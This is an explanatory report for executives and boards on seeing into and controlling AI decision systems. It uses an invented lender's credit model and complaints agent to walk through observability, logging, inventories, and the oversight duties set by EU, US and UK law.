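# What Executives and Boards Can See and Change in AI Decision-Making

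## Who answers for a model's decisions, and why its behaviour is hard to see

Many companies let artificial intelligence make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which insurance claims need further review, and whether a complaint leads to a refund. Overseeing such a system means finding out what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and changing or stopping it when it is not. Most of the people responsible for this oversight did not build the system, and many could not have built it. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases or payment systems.

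The example lender is an invented company that receives 20,000 loan applications a month. Its own staff developed the scoring model that gives each applicant a credit score. A scoring model turns a fixed set of facts about a case into a number or class. The lender also receives 10,000 complaints a month, which it handles with an agent bought from an outside supplier. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the account, writes a reply and may refund up to £200 each time, so in principle it could pay out £2 million a month. The supplier is the agent's provider and the lender is its deployer. The lender is both provider and deployer of the credit model.

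### Rules that someone wrote and behaviour that no one wrote

A lender might once have used a written rule to decline anyone who had missed two payments in the past year or whose repayments would take more than 40% of take-home pay. A director could read the rule quickly, work out how it would treat any applicant, and object to the 40% limit. If the lender then lowered the limit to 35%, everyone would know what had changed.

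Developers built the credit model differently. They gathered records of old loans, including what the lender had known about each borrower and whether the borrower repaid. A fitting procedure then repeatedly adjusted a large set of numbers until further changes barely improved the match between the model's scores and the repayment record. Those numbers are the model. No one chose them, and usually no single number stands for "missed two payments". Learned behaviour is what a model does because of patterns fitted to data, rather than because someone wrote a rule. An example would be giving lower scores to people who moved house recently.

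The agent is the same kind of model, but far larger, with billions of numbers fitted mostly to text unrelated to loans. The lender writes instructions for it in plain English, and a director can read those like any other policy. But the instructions are one more input to the model, so they make some behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

Some learned models are small enough to read. A decision tree with six branches fits on a page, and a manager can follow it almost as easily as the old rule. Other models combine too many numbers in too many ways for anyone to follow.

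### Observability

Control engineers faced an earlier version of this problem with physical machinery, where instruments can measure some quantities but not others. Rudolf Kalman's *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) defined the problem precisely. A system's state is the smallest set of numbers needed to predict what it will do next, and its outputs are what instruments can measure directly. A system is observable if measurements of its outputs over a finite interval are enough to work out its state.

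Two leaking tanks make the idea concrete. A single gauge shows their combined contents. Tank A loses half its water every hour and tank B loses two-thirds. The gauge reads 10 litres, and an hour later 4. With *a* and *b* for the starting contents,

*a* + *b* = 10 and *a*/2 + *b*/3 = 4,

which has one solution, *a* = 4 and *b* = 6. Two readings of one gauge reveal both tanks. Now let both tanks lose half their water every hour. The gauge reads 10, then 5, then 2.5, and every new equation merely repeats the one before. Four litres and six would fit, and so would one and nine. A year of readings would not help. Kalman's test generalises this: a linear system with one output and *n* state variables is observable exactly when *n* successive readings give *n* independent equations.

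So even a long and perfectly accurate record of a system's outputs may not show how the system works inside. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, explained that an engineer who has only a system's responses to its inputs can find equations that reproduce them, but must then ask which of the "possibly very many" such systems is the real one. He added that for some systems whose equations change over time, one version that fits the responses is stable and another is unstable.

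None of this mathematics transfers directly to a credit model. Kalman's results were for linear systems, and in 1963 he wrote that nothing was known about nonlinear problems of this kind. Methods exist now, but *Observability*, a reference page from the engineering institute IEEE, describes them as more demanding. The lender can also open the credit model's file and look at every number in it, whereas the water level was hidden from the engineer. But the lender has no way to work out from those numbers how the model treats, say, people who have just changed jobs. With the agent, the lender is closer to Kalman's engineer, because the provider keeps the numbers and the lender sees only the inputs and outputs.

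Software engineers later borrowed the word for running large computer systems. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a technical handbook chapter, defines it as how well people can understand and explain any condition their software gets into, including one nobody predicted, without writing new code to investigate. It describes monitoring more narrowly, as listing known failures, setting thresholds and waiting for alarms. The chapter was written by people who sell observability tools, as it acknowledges, and is probably too hard on ordinary monitoring, but the distinction is useful. An alarm on total refunds will catch an agent that suddenly pays everybody, but it won't help a manager who wants to know in March whether bereaved customers have had worse replies since January. The manager can find that out only if the stored records happen to include the necessary details.

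Consultants have since applied the term to AI. PwC's *Observability* (2026) describes the practice as collecting data from each AI action so that an organisation can see what is happening and why. In PwC's example, a company chatbot starts giving poor answers, and an operations team can use the records to trace the fault to a new version of the underlying language model or to outdated data. The team needs that information, but it doesn't explain why the new version handles the same questions worse.

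For the people who answer for a model, observability is best understood as the degree to which they can work out a system's state and reasons from its outputs and records. Observability alone does not let them change the system's behaviour, an ability called controllability. *Controllability and Observability*, a set of teaching notes on software from the University of Texas at Austin, treats both as necessary for control.

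### Same decisions, different reasons

Suppose the lender has two candidate credit models. One relies heavily on missed payments and the other on time at the current address. Among past borrowers these facts usually went together, so the models agree on 97% of applicants. With 20,000 applicants a month, they disagree on 600, each of whom would get a loan under one model and be refused under the other. If each model is right about 300 of them, the two are equally accurate, and the lender can't use accuracy to determine which model it has or which it should prefer.

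Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which a crime looks different from four perspectives. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as two models giving similar predictions on the same input while attaching different importance to the facts about the case. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) recounts an experiment that the statistician Leo Breiman reported in 2001. He retrained a neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting values, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error, each giving "a different picture". *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) adds two other sources of this variety, the choices developers make and data that contain too little information to single out one solution.

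*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) ran a larger test, taking the ten best-performing models for each of 81 datasets and comparing how they ranked the input facts by importance. In one comparison, the same fact ranked first in some models and eleventh of twenty in others, though the models were almost equally accurate. Explanation software produced the rankings, so it may account for some of the differences. Even so, an executive would be rash to infer from "the model is 90% accurate" that it is accurate for sensible reasons.

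*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this literature, acknowledges that conflicting predictions are not inherently harmful. A lender with several equally accurate models can choose the one whose reasons it can defend. *Allocation Multiplicity* notes that researchers can list every near-best model for some simple kinds of model, including certain decision trees. For neural networks, they can only search for examples.

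### Four kinds of sight

Records, which show what happened in a particular case, are the easiest to get. A log is a stored record of events, and a trace links all the events behind one decision in order. For a refused loan, the trace would hold the facts that went into the model, the version in use, the score and the letter. For a complaint, it would hold the customer's message, each account lookup, the reply and any payment. Someone has to set up the logging beforehand, because no one can recover events that the system never stored.

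A manager learns little about a model's overall behaviour by reading records one at a time. If a fault affects one application in 500, or 40 people a month, a manager who reads 50 files picked at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no affected files. To learn how often something happens and to whom, managers need measurements over many cases, such as approval rates, defaults among approved borrowers, refunds per thousand complaints, and the same figures for particular groups of customers. These measurements don't cover situations that have not come up yet. PwC points out that no one can test an AI system on every possible input, so a good record over last year's applicants is evidence about next year's only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

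Neither shows a refused applicant why they were refused. For that, the lender needs an explanation of the individual case, showing which facts lowered the score or what would have had to be different. With a complex scoring model, this is normally a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the fact. At best it describes this model. If another model with the same accuracy would have refused the same person for a different reason, the explanation is weak evidence of what makes borrowers default. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* warns business researchers against treating explanations as that kind of evidence.

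The model's internals, meaning its fitted numbers and the calculations they perform, are the hardest thing to inspect. Only inspecting them directly addresses how the model gets its answers and what it would do in a situation it has never met. This takes a few minutes for the six-branch decision tree, but for a large language model it is specialist research with partial results. PwC writes that observability data can reveal what is happening inside AI systems, but its examples, such as prompts, outputs, response times and logged reasoning, are records rather than internals. An agent's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, is also a record and may not match the underlying calculation.

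### Who sees what

Several people and teams stand between the credit model and the board. The accountable executive is the named senior manager who answers for the system's results. Independent reviewers are risk or compliance staff who test a model they didn't build. Internal audit checks whether everyone else did their work. At the example lender, people in each position see roughly the following.

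| Who | Sees first-hand | Receives in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Team running the model | Individual records, alerts, test results, the credit model's own numbers | The provider's notes on the agent |
| Independent reviewers | Model documents, samples of data, their own tests | The team's account of daily problems |
| Internal audit | Sampled files and evidence that checks took place | Most of what it knows about model behaviour |
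| Accountable executive | A few cases, usually ones that went wrong | Performance figures, exceptions, reviewers' findings |
| Board | Almost no individual decisions | Reports from the executive and from audit |
| Provider of the agent | The agent's internals, training and version changes | Whatever the lender reports about complaints |

Detail is lost at each level of reporting, even when everyone is honest. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund in 300 of a month's 10,000 complaints. The team can open all 300, but the executive sees only that 97% were handled correctly, and the board sees a green square on a page. Now suppose all 300 came from the 600 customers who wrote in poor English. Half of that group got the wrong answer, but neither the 97% nor the green square shows this, though both are accurate.

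Directors are badly placed to notice how a model behaves. Jørgensen (2026) observes in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that they meet periodically and have historically depended on management to decide what information they receive. She expects AI tools to narrow this information gap by letting directors analyse more for themselves. They may well do so with the material they already receive, but a tool that reads board papers cannot recover a breakdown by customer group if the papers omit it.

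Naming someone to answer for a model's decisions is easier than understanding the model. Henderson and Smith's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI* advises directors to ask how management assigns accountability for AI work to specific people or departments. In the 2024 survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 84% of firms reported an accountable person for their AI framework, though most reported three or more accountable people or bodies, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). Yet nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of what they had deployed, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. If those percentages share a base, at least roughly three in ten firms had someone accountable for AI that the firm only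 partly understood. The figures are old for this field. A new round of the survey, which also covers agents, was open until 31 July 2026, according to Whittaker's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

Buying a system from a third party divides sight of it further. Third parties supplied a third of the AI uses in the 2024 survey, up from 17% two years earlier, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. The example lender cannot examine its agent's internals. The provider can, but it lacks the lender's knowledge of the customers and does not know which of them should have had a refund. Unless their contract requires them to share what they know, neither has all four kinds of sight of the system that pays out the money.

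## What the law and supervisors expect leaders to see and control

When a company uses a learned model, laws require things such as records of what the model did, people with the authority to overrule it, and reasons given to the customer. Few require an executive or director to understand how the model calculates its answers. The example lender is British, so UK rules apply to it. EU law would also apply if it lent to people in the EU. American bank regulators address their guidance to banks, and Delaware court rulings on directors bind companies incorporated in that state, which include many of the largest in the US.

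These expectations also differ in force. A court or regulator can punish a breach of a binding rule. Guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice. A firm that ignores it may not have broken any law, but it should expect questions if something goes wrong.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Those duties would have started on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements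 for checking compliance. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses and warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the postponement left the main duties on logging, oversight and explanation in place. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents for certain biometric systems, such as when each use began and ended, but has no such list for credit models. A lender could record only a time, an application number and a score, argue that it had complied, and still be unable to work out why the score was low. Leaders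 who want to investigate decisions will have to ask for fuller records than the Act requires.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate" to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records that EU financial law already requires. Six months is short for credit, because someone with a two-year loan may not default until the second year. To compare each score with the loan's outcome, the lender would have to keep every record for 24 months, which means holding 480,000 decisions at a time instead of 120,000. The period for a credit model should probably be that long, although data protection law limits how long a company may keep personal data.

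Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The provider must report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", although this is some of the information a director would most want. A buyer who cares about either should require it in the contract.

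For the credit model, the lender would write these instructions for itself. Its own staff would also carry out the formal check that the model meets the Act's requirements, because Article 43 does not provide an outside assessor for credit scoring. If weak internal reviewers miss a problem, the Act provides no one else to catch it before launch.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to override it in any particular case and interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though they may still miss errors.

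Executives decide who has the authority to halt the credit model. The model handles more than 900 applications each working day, so if the person monitoring it needs three managers' consent to halt it, hundreds of people may receive decisions before it stops. Halting it is safe only if the lender has another way to decide applications, such as a simple written rule or enough trained staff.

Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It must also inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay, and both duties apply even without proof. Financial institutions can satisfy the Act's duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules in EU financial law, but that provision mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend appears to remain.

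Under Article 27, deployers of credit-scoring systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they could suffer, and what the company will do if those harms occur. Breaches of the main provider and deployer duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

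The complaints agent probably falls outside these rules, since no Annex III use obviously covers refunds. But under Article 25, a company that gives an existing AI system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the complaints team let the agent judge whether struggling customers were creditworthy enough for another loan, the lender would take on a provider's duties for a model whose internals it cannot inspect. The supplier would not have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use beforehand.

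### What a refused customer can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already sets binding rules on explaining automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the rating was reached, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. A court-appointed expert thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other scores calculated in the same way.

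In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court (the CJEU) ruled that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company can't refuse to explain because its model is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if facts about them had been different. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

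To explain what was "actually applied" in a decision, a company needs detailed records. Suppose the example lender refuses someone in June, updates its credit model in July and receives a request for an explanation in September. An explanation based on the July version might name the wrong facts, so the lender needs the June version, the data it used and the score it produced. The GDPR also gives people a right to have a human intervene and to contest an automated decision, so someone must have the power to change the result as well as explain it.

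Adding a human signature does not necessarily take a decision outside these rules. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people who suffer a significant adverse decision demand an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a human made the final choice. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect on credit decisions before December 2027.

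UK courts may take a 2025 ruling by the EU court into account, but they don't have to follow it. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled people refused credit to specific reasons, whatever model the lender uses.

### American guidance on bank models

For 15 years, large American banks managed their models under a guidance letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance explains in more detail than the AI Act how an organisation should check a scoring model.

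How much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, with more weight on uses such as managing financial risk or meeting regulatory requirements. If the example lender's applicants ask for £5,000 on average, its credit model assesses £100 million of requested lending a month and controls the company's main financial risk, so it is clearly material. A model that predicts how many call-centre staff to schedule on Mondays is immaterial, and for such a model a bank may need to do little more than list it, watch its performance and notice if its use is growing. The bank assesses complexity separately, as part of a model's inherent risk.

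This test can miss serious unfairness to small groups of customers, because the regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences and such unfairness may cost the company little. The 300 refunds wrongly refused to customers with poor English would total at most £60,000 a month, so a lender that ranked its systems only by money might never examine those refusals.

Material models also need what the regulators call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. Those people need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and standing in the organisation. A junior analyst who finds a serious fault but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge, and neither does a senior developer reviewing their own work. The regulators care more about the rigour of the review than about the reviewers' place in the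 organisational structure.

Once a model is running, the bank should monitor whether it still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change. This includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes. If the results fall outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance sets no universal timetable or error limit. It applies the same principles to purchased models, even when the vendor withholds the code and training data.

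This guidance is optional, and the regulators wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, however, they add that they may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that stem from poor model management. A bank that loses heavily through an unmonitored model could therefore still face action.

The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of scope because it is new and changing quickly, and they expect banks to choose suitable controls under their own governance. A US bank with the example lender's two systems would therefore have guidance for the credit model but none for the agent that pays refunds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including these newer systems.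 A request for information collects comments and creates no duties, so it would not by itself provide the missing guidance. The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

### When directors are personally liable

Delaware law can hold directors personally liable for failing to oversee their company. The duty is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company charged over payments to doctors for referrals. Under later Delaware rulings that refined the duty, shareholders can win by showing either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on central risks, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

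Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing in their duty. A board that asked for reports, read them and badly misjudged the danger is not liable under this rule. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on, and courts dismiss many of these cases before trial.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In the 2023 *McDonald's* litigation, a lower court held that officers also owe the duty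 of oversight, each within their own area. It allowed a claim that the former head of human resources had ignored signs of sexual harassment. Weeks later it dismissed the claims against the company's directors, who had responded when the problem reached them.

None of these cases concerned AI. A closer comparison may be the 2022 suit against the directors of SolarWinds, brought after hackers used the company's software to reach its customers. The court dismissed the suit because, even if the board's reporting on cybersecurity was poor, that did not amount to bad faith, and the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly let the company break the law. By that reasoning, directors would face more legal risk from a model that discriminates illegally after repeated warnings than from one that only loses money.

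The duty would require little of the example lender's board. The credit model is surely mission critical to a company whose business is lending, and a board that never asked for a report on it would closely resemble Blue Bell's. But a board that regularly received the 97% figure for correct complaint handling would have a reporting system and no obvious warning, so it would probably be safe from liability even though half of one customer group was getting wrong answers. Directors who want to know what their models do have to do much more than Delaware law requires.

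### The UK's reliance on named managers

UK financial regulators have decided not to write AI-specific rules. They rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime. Under that regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. These duties are already binding and apply to both the credit model and the complaints agent.

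The FCA considers senior managers no less accountable when their firm uses AI, even if it has outsourced the system, according to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). The law firm adds that the FCA treats data quality as a matter of conduct rather than a technical detail, and that firms should understand where training data came from and what its limitations are. The example lender would struggle to find this out for its agent because the provider holds the information.

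It is less clear which manager is accountable. Regulators have said that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that in practice this will often put the focus on the chief operations function (SMF24), because its holder normally oversees technology. But operations staff rarely decide what a fair refund is. At the example lender, the operations chief might run the agent while the head of complaints sets its instructions and the finance director approves the £200 limit. If the agent then refuses 300 valid claims, each manager could plausibly say another was responsible. The lender can prevent this by writing down in advance who is accountable for the results and who may switch the agent off.

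According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026 and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers.

The FCA's first substantial response was the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services, published in July. Freshfields (2026) explains that the review's central theme is a move from assistance to delegation, and that it acknowledges the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty will come under pressure as AI systems begin to act for firms and customers. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes the review's "autonomy spectrum", along which people move from doing a task themselves to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing results.

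The complaints agent is already near the far end of that spectrum. Its manager does not approve each refund, so "reasonable steps" would have to mean setting sensible limits, checking results and acting on the findings. The review leaves the two regimes unchanged, though A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*). The FCA also committed to reviewing, within three to six months, which activities it regulates.

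On 19 October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work, contact with industry and testing schemes for firms. The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to produce evidence. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarised the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

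David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. He is partly right, because a manager may recognise poor practice in an example and still not know whether reasonable steps would mean reading 50 complaint files a month or 500. But a fixed number would suit some firms badly and encourage others to stop once they had reached it. Latham & Watkins reports that firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI-specific rules but have found it hard to apply the existing ones to new situations.

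On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in financial services. The FCA's reminder that month about senior managers' obligations is clearer about who is responsible for the agent's refunds than about how closely anyone must watch them.

### What each duty presupposes

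The most detailed requirements, in the EU and the US, cover the credit model and largely leave out the complaints agent. The British and Delaware duties cover both but are less specific about what leaders should look at. To meet any of these requirements, someone has to put the evidence and the power to act in place before a problem appears.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Evidence it presupposes | Power it presupposes |
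|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Not yet in force; 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Stored events for each decision, for at least six months | Access to logs that the provider holds |
| Obtain and follow the provider's instructions (Articles 13 and 26) | As above | Tested accuracy, known limits, results for relevant groups | A contract that secures this information |
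| Oversee and suspend (Articles 14 and 26) | As above | Signs of anomalies and of risk to people | Authority to override a decision and halt the system |
| Explain an automated refusal (GDPR and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) | Binding in the EU | The data, model version and score actually used | Someone able to reconsider and change the decision |
| Manage model risk (SR 26-2) | US guidance; excludes generative and agentic AI | A list of models, validation results, outcomes analysis | Reviewers with enough standing to get a model changed |
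| Oversee central risks (*Caremark* and later cases) | Binding on directors and officers of Delaware companies | Regular reports to the board and a record of its response to warnings | Ability to demand information and order a correction |
| Take reasonable steps (Senior Managers Regime) | Binding in the UK | A named owner, and proof of what that person checked and did | Control over the system's limits, staff and supplier |
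| Deliver good customer outcomes (Consumer Duty) | Binding in the UK; the FCA's examples are guidance | Results for customers, including vulnerable ones | Ability to change the service and put past errors right |

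## Listing the systems in use and recording what they decide

A company can keep records only for the systems it knows about, so oversight starts with an inventory of every AI system in use. Draft guidelines on AI risk from Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), treated finding the systems, listing them and judging their importance as the foundation for the rest, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all AI technologies, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. The requirements on oversight and risk management start in October 2027 and those on controls during a system's life in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence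 Risk Management*. The example lender isn't bound by these guidelines, but it also needs an inventory of its AI systems.

### What the inventory holds

An entry should let someone who has never seen the system find out what it decides, who is accountable for it and how the company would manage without it.

| | Credit model | Complaints agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affected | Whether an applicant gets a loan | The reply to a complaint and any refund |
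| Accountable executive | Chief credit officer | Operations chief |
| Version | Model 4.2, since 3 March | Provider's agent 7.1, with version 23 of the lender's instructions |
| Provider | The lender | Outside supplier |
| Data | Application form, credit agency file, past repayments | Customer's message, account records, refund policy |
| Powers to act | Sets the score that decides the application | Sends replies and pays up to £200 |
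| Fallback | A written rule and trained underwriters | Complaints staff |

The agent needs two version numbers because a change by either company can alter its behaviour.

Most companies list their AI systems by asking their own teams. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Trust OS* that lists made this way are always incomplete and out of date, because a developer can connect a product to a language model far faster than anyone can review it. They call the undeclared systems "shadow AI". They propose software that reads the operating data engineers already collect about calls to language models and registers any system missing from the list. They expect the resulting list to be more complete and current than any made by hand. Some of them work for consultancies and technology companies, and their claim is probably too strong, because the software can find only systems that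 already send data to a platform it can read. An engineer's experiment on a personal account may send none.

The lender can catch some of these experiments by looking for card payments to AI companies and network connections to their servers. Neither check finds AI features inside bought software, because the model runs on the supplier's servers. Suppose the supplier of the lender's call-recording software adds a feature that rates how distressed a caller sounds, and staff start using the rating to decide who gets a payment holiday. The lender sees no new bill or traffic. To find out, someone has to read the supplier's release notes, ask about AI at each renewal, require notice of new features in the contract, and ask staff what they rely on. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final guidelines hold institutions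 accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. A firm in Singapore therefore probably could not excuse itself by saying it had not noticed the feature.

### Ranking by consequence

No company can examine every entry equally closely. According to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, the MAS draft proposed ranking uses of AI by impact (how much harm an error could do), complexity (how hard the system is to understand) and reliance (how far the company acts on the system's output without another check).

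On a scale of one to three, the credit model might score three for impact, two for complexity and three for reliance. The agent might score two, three and three. Both total eight out of nine and belong in the top group, although a ranking by money alone would put the agent far down the list. The credit model comes first in that group because a wrongly refused loan usually matters more to a customer than a wrongly refused £200.

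Adding up scores can mislead, though. Suppose the lender uses a short formula to choose which late borrowers to pass to debt collectors, and staff check every case. The formula scores three for impact and one each for complexity and reliance. Its total of five would place it closer to a staff-scheduling tool than to the agent, even though a mistake could send a collector to the wrong person's home. A top score for impact should be enough to put a system in the top group.

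### When an approved system takes on a new job

An entry describes a system as it was when someone wrote the entry. Suppose the lender's collections team starts using the credit scores to decide which late borrowers to call first. The model hasn't changed, and its version number, documents and approval are still correct, but no one has tested the scores for this new purpose.

In July 2026 Eva Erpenbach, who founded a research institute on AI governance, argued in *Board Oversight of AI* that ordinary controls miss this kind of change. A system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its practical role shifts. Staff may defer to a tool that was meant to support their decisions until the tool is in effect making them. A team may take a model that summarises documents and use it to rank or screen them, which creates different legal risks. A provider's routine update may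 also change a system's behaviour without prompting a review, because the paperwork still refers to the original authorisation.

Her remedy is "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and answers to the same duty as the one the company approved. She adds that certain events may reopen approval between these checks, such as material model updates, changes of provider and new links to other tools. For the example lender, a working list would be:

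- The provider updates the agent, or the lender retrains the credit model.
- The lender changes the agent's instructions in a way that affects who gets a refund.
- The system starts using a new source of data, or starts remembering earlier conversations.
- The agent gains a new tool or a higher refund limit.
- Another team starts using the output.
- Staff who are supposed to check the output almost never change it.
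- The lender changes supplier, or offers the service to a new kind of customer.

Erpenbach offers an argument and typical situations rather than data, so it is unclear how often systems change role. She also doesn't specify which updates are "material". If the provider updates the agent every month and each update needs full approval, reviewers will probably be approving updates without reading them within months. It would be sensible to require full approval when an update lets the system do something new to a customer, and a short recorded test when only the version has changed.

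The collections team's use of the scores is harder to catch because no one released or bought anything. If the lender logs which teams retrieve credit scores, a reviewer can compare those teams with the inventory entry twice a year. Software can't detect as directly when a clerk has stopped thinking about the agent's suggestions, but a log showing that staff rarely change them would give a reviewer a reason to check.

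### What it takes to reconstruct one decision

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing records by whether a reviewer can use them alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the material the system looked up, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. The paper covers agents that trade shares, but the test works just as well for a declined loan or a refund.

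| To store | Declined loan | Agent refund |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every fact the model received, with its source | The customer's message and attachments |
| Versions | The model, and the code that prepared its data | The agent, its language model and the lender's instructions |
| Settings | The cut-off score and any fixed rules | The randomness setting, refund limit and available tools |
| Retrieved documents | Usually none | The refund policy and account notes as they read that day |
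| Tool calls | The request to the credit agency and its reply | Every lookup and payment, with amounts, results and failed attempts |
| Output | Score, decision and letter | Reply and refund |
| Human action | Any referral or override, with a name and reason | Any approval or correction, with a name and reason |
| Time | Of each step | Of each step |

The lender has to store the facts themselves, because credit agencies keep updating their files. If the lender keeps only a reference number and fetches the file again in September, it may explain a June refusal by citing debts the applicant took on in August.

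A log can also include every action but record too little about each one to be of much use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately measures the share of important actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary details recorded for each one. Suppose the log includes all 30,000 tool calls the agent makes in a month, so the first measure is 100%. If a reviewer needs five details of each call (the tool, time, account, amount and result) but the log holds only the tool and the time, the second measure is 40%. A manager could prove that the agent used the payment tool at 14:07, but not how much it paid.

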